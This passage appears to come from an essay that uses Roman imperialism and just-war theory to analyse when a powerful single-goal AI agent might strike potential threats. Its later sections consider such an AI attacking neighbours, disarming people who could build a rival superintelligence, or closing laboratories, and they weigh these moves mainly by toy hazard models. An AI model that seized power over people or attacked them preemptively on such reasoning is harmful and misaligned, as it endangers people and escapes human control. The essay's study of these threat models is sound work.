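Rome began as one city among many and ended up ruling the Mediterranean. Many Romans believed they had conquered it in self-defence. Cicero wrote that they had gained dominion over the world by defending their allies. Osborne mentions in *Cultures of Empire* that Polybius, before him, had noticed that the Romans took care to find security reasons for every war of conquest.

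In the nineteenth century Theodor Mommsen gave the claim a scholarly form. He wrote that the Roman government had been forced into world rule and had wanted only to control Italy. The American historian Tenney Frank later developed this into the theory of "defensive imperialism". But Lange shows in *Mommsen and Imperialism Revisited* that the exception for Italy was a large one, because Mommsen thought Italy had natural borders and counted the conquest of everyone inside them as unification. He used similar reasoning to defend Prussia's annexation of Schleswig and Holstein after its war with Denmark, partly because the German navy needed bases. An agent can make almost any expansion look defensive if it can first decide which places naturally belong to it.

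Schumpeter, in *Rome and America, through Schumpeter's Eyes*, mocked Rome's claims of danger. From the wars with Carthage to Augustus, he said, the Romans saw some interest under threat in every corner of the known world. If the interest wasn't theirs, it belonged to an ally, and if they had no ally, they invented one. He thought the real explanation was which classes at home stood to gain. Yet he didn't call the later Empire imperialist, although it was almost continuously at war, because its policy aimed only to preserve what it had. Judged by conduct rather than aims, the two periods look much more alike.

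The historian Neville Morley agrees that few Roman wars were really defensive but thinks the Romans' fear was often genuine, if sometimes groundless. Celtic raiders had sacked Rome around 386 BC, and later Pyrrhus and Hannibal brought armies to Italy. The Romans came to see any state outside their control as a possible threat, if only because it might join a stronger enemy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that sees humans in much the same way. Morley adds that each Roman victory persuaded others that they had to check Rome's power, which then confirmed the Romans' suspicions. In the model, s represents this effect.

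Since 1979 the debate over Roman imperialism has centred on William Harris, who argued that Rome was exceptionally warlike and fought for glory and profit. Arthur Eckstein replied with a version of realism, arguing that every state in the ancient Mediterranean had to be aggressive to survive, so Rome's aggression can't explain its success. Athens was at war in two years out of three between 497 and 338 BC, and the Hellenistic kingdoms had only six years of peace between 323 and 160 BC. *Exploring Roman Imperialism* (Moreno Leoni, 2021) reports that Harris has since answered that no comparable state regularly kept so large a share of its citizens under arms or enslaved so many prisoners.

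Erskine (2008) identified a weakness in Eckstein's evidence in a review. Much of the support for a realist view of the ancient world comes from Thucydides and Polybius, whom Eckstein himself treats as founders of realism. Erskine also noticed that, at about the time the Vietnam War was ending, historians writing in English began to favour the view that Rome was aggressive.

Rome's history comes unusually close to meeting the conditions of the third test, because its most dangerous enemies did disappear. Hannibal's war ended in 201 BC with Carthage reduced to a minor state, and by 167 BC Rome had also defeated the great kings of the east. Rich, in *Fear, greed and glory*, shows that the Romans then fought less. They had kept twenty or more legions in service for most of Hannibal's war, but averaged 8.75 from 200 to 168 BC and about 6.5 from 167 to 91 BC. Triumphs, the processions that celebrated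 major victories, fell from 1.15 a year to 0.6. Many consuls spent their year in office in Italy without fighting, although the unconquered Alps were close by.

That looks like a protector relaxing, but Rich suggests that the senate wanted to save manpower and that ambitious senators blocked one another's chances of glory. The Romans also didn't relax completely. Quillin (2009), reviewing *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome*, points to wars that Rome seems to have chosen freely after it had no equal, including the destruction of Carthage, Caesar's conquest of Gaul and Crassus's attack on Parthia. Eckstein's study ends in 188 BC, so it doesn't cover most of these wars.

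By then war had also become a source of income. Plunder and payments from defeated states brought in about 46,000 talents of silver between roughly 200 and 157 BC, and Moreno Leoni cites one account in which wars funded further wars. An army raised for protection can therefore create people who profit from using it. Rich concludes that fear, greed and glory all played a part. Rome is an imperfect model for an agent with a single goal because so many people made decisions for different reasons, though it may be a better model for an agent that depends on many delegates.

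### A rule that others can use

An agent that attacks others because they might become dangerous gives them good reason to think it is dangerous. Suppose its rule is to strike anyone who might one day be able to take away what it values, provided the odds are good. The agent has great power and has shown it will use that power, so it fits the rule's description of a target better than most of its victims did. If the rule justifies the agent's strikes, it also justifies others in striking the agent when their odds are good.

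Destroying a harmless third party can give an agent's neighbours more reason to attack it. Suppose they think the agent adds a hazard of 0.0001 a year to the things they value, and that other dangers add 0.001. In the strike model, they would need a 91 per cent chance of success before attacking. If the agent then destroys a harmless third party and they raise their estimate of the hazard it adds to 0.001, a 50 per cent chance is enough.

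The agent can't justify an exception for itself by saying that it wants only one red car, because any of its neighbours could say the same and none of them can prove it. Hobbes would perhaps conclude that everyone has the same right to attack, but that doesn't help the agent, which would prefer that its neighbours not use that right.

How much the symmetry restrains an agent depends on how powerful the agents around it are. An agent that cares only about its car doesn't care whether its rule is fair, so the rule's permission for others to attack it matters only if somebody can. Among agents of roughly equal power, such an attack is a serious danger. A superintelligence that nobody could harm might ignore the symmetry, although it could still meet an equal later, who might then hold its record against it.

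### Whether a growing neighbour is enough

Writers on the ethics of war have long considered narrower rules. In *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, an extract from his 1625 treatise, Grotius denies that fear of a neighbour's growing strength can justify a war. He says we must be morally certain that the neighbour has the forces to injure us and fully intends to.

*Defense of Person and Property*, a chapter of the same treatise, gives the reasoning for individuals. I may act first if an assailant seizes a weapon, apparently to kill me, but I may not kill someone I discover plotting to poison me, because knowing about the plot may let me escape it or go to the law. Grotius quotes Livy's remark that people who guard against their fears "make themselves objects of terror". He also quotes a passage about gladiators, who must kill or die, and says that ordinary life isn't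 like that.

The comparison with gladiators is more useful for agents with no court to turn to, because Grotius's answer to the poison plot relies partly on the law and is harder to apply to them. Whether these agents are like gladiators depends on what else they can do. If defences, watching or bargaining would keep the car almost as safe, the agent doesn't have the gladiators' excuse.

The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Vattel held that only a sovereign may make war, since peace couldn't last if any private person could disturb it. This limits who can act on their fears, but each sovereign still judges its own case. Vattel agreed with Grotius that power alone is not an injury, but he was more willing to act on signs of bad intentions. If a growing state has already shown itself to be unjust or greedy for power, its neighbours may demand guarantees, and they needn't wait for certainty when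 waiting would be too dangerous. Meanwhile, they can form an alliance, since that injures nobody.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), also rejects war against a neighbour that is merely growing. He accepts a first strike if the other side clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and has made waiting much riskier than fighting. He thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions.

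Rules that require evidence of intent avoid the symmetry problem in principle. An agent that attacks only those who are preparing to attack isn't preparing to attack anyone else, so it doesn't become a target under its own rule. But the agent must read the evidence correctly. If it has ten peaceful neighbours and a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for hostile, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40 per cent. A strike on that neighbour would give the others real evidence against the agent, and under Vattel's looser standard it might then have to offer them guarantees or face an attack.

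Disarming a rival without annexing it seems less likely to frighten others, since the agent takes no territory. Disarmament doesn't escape the symmetry, though, unless the agent would accept the same treatment. Carthage shows how hard it can be to stop at disarmament. After Hannibal's defeat, Rome forbade the Carthaginians to make war without its permission, which left them exposed to decades of harassment by neighbouring Numidia. When they fought back, Rome sent an army. They surrendered, handing over 300 hostages and then all the weapons in the city. The Romans next ordered them to abandon the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea, because a people with a harbour might become powerful again. The Carthaginians refused, and by 146 BC Rome had destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

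An AI that feared a second superintelligence would face a similar choice about how much to take from the people who could build one. Most of those people intend the AI no harm, so Grotius, Vattel and Walzer would all forbid attacking them merely because of what they might be able to do. It would be easier to justify closing a laboratory that was about to release a hostile rival.

Waiting for evidence may make the agent less safe, because a rival could hide its intentions until the agent can no longer strike successfully. But following such a rule can also make the agent safer if others fear it less as a result. Suppose the rule lowers s in the stopping-point model from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The agent can then hold 46 units of power instead of 23, and the car lasts an expected 947 years instead of 752. The agent gains from the rule as long as waiting for evidence adds less than about 0.00027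 to the yearly hazard. If nobody is strong enough to threaten the agent, s is already close to zero and the rule barely makes the agent safer. The agent would then need another reason to follow the rule, such as concern for the people it would otherwise attack.
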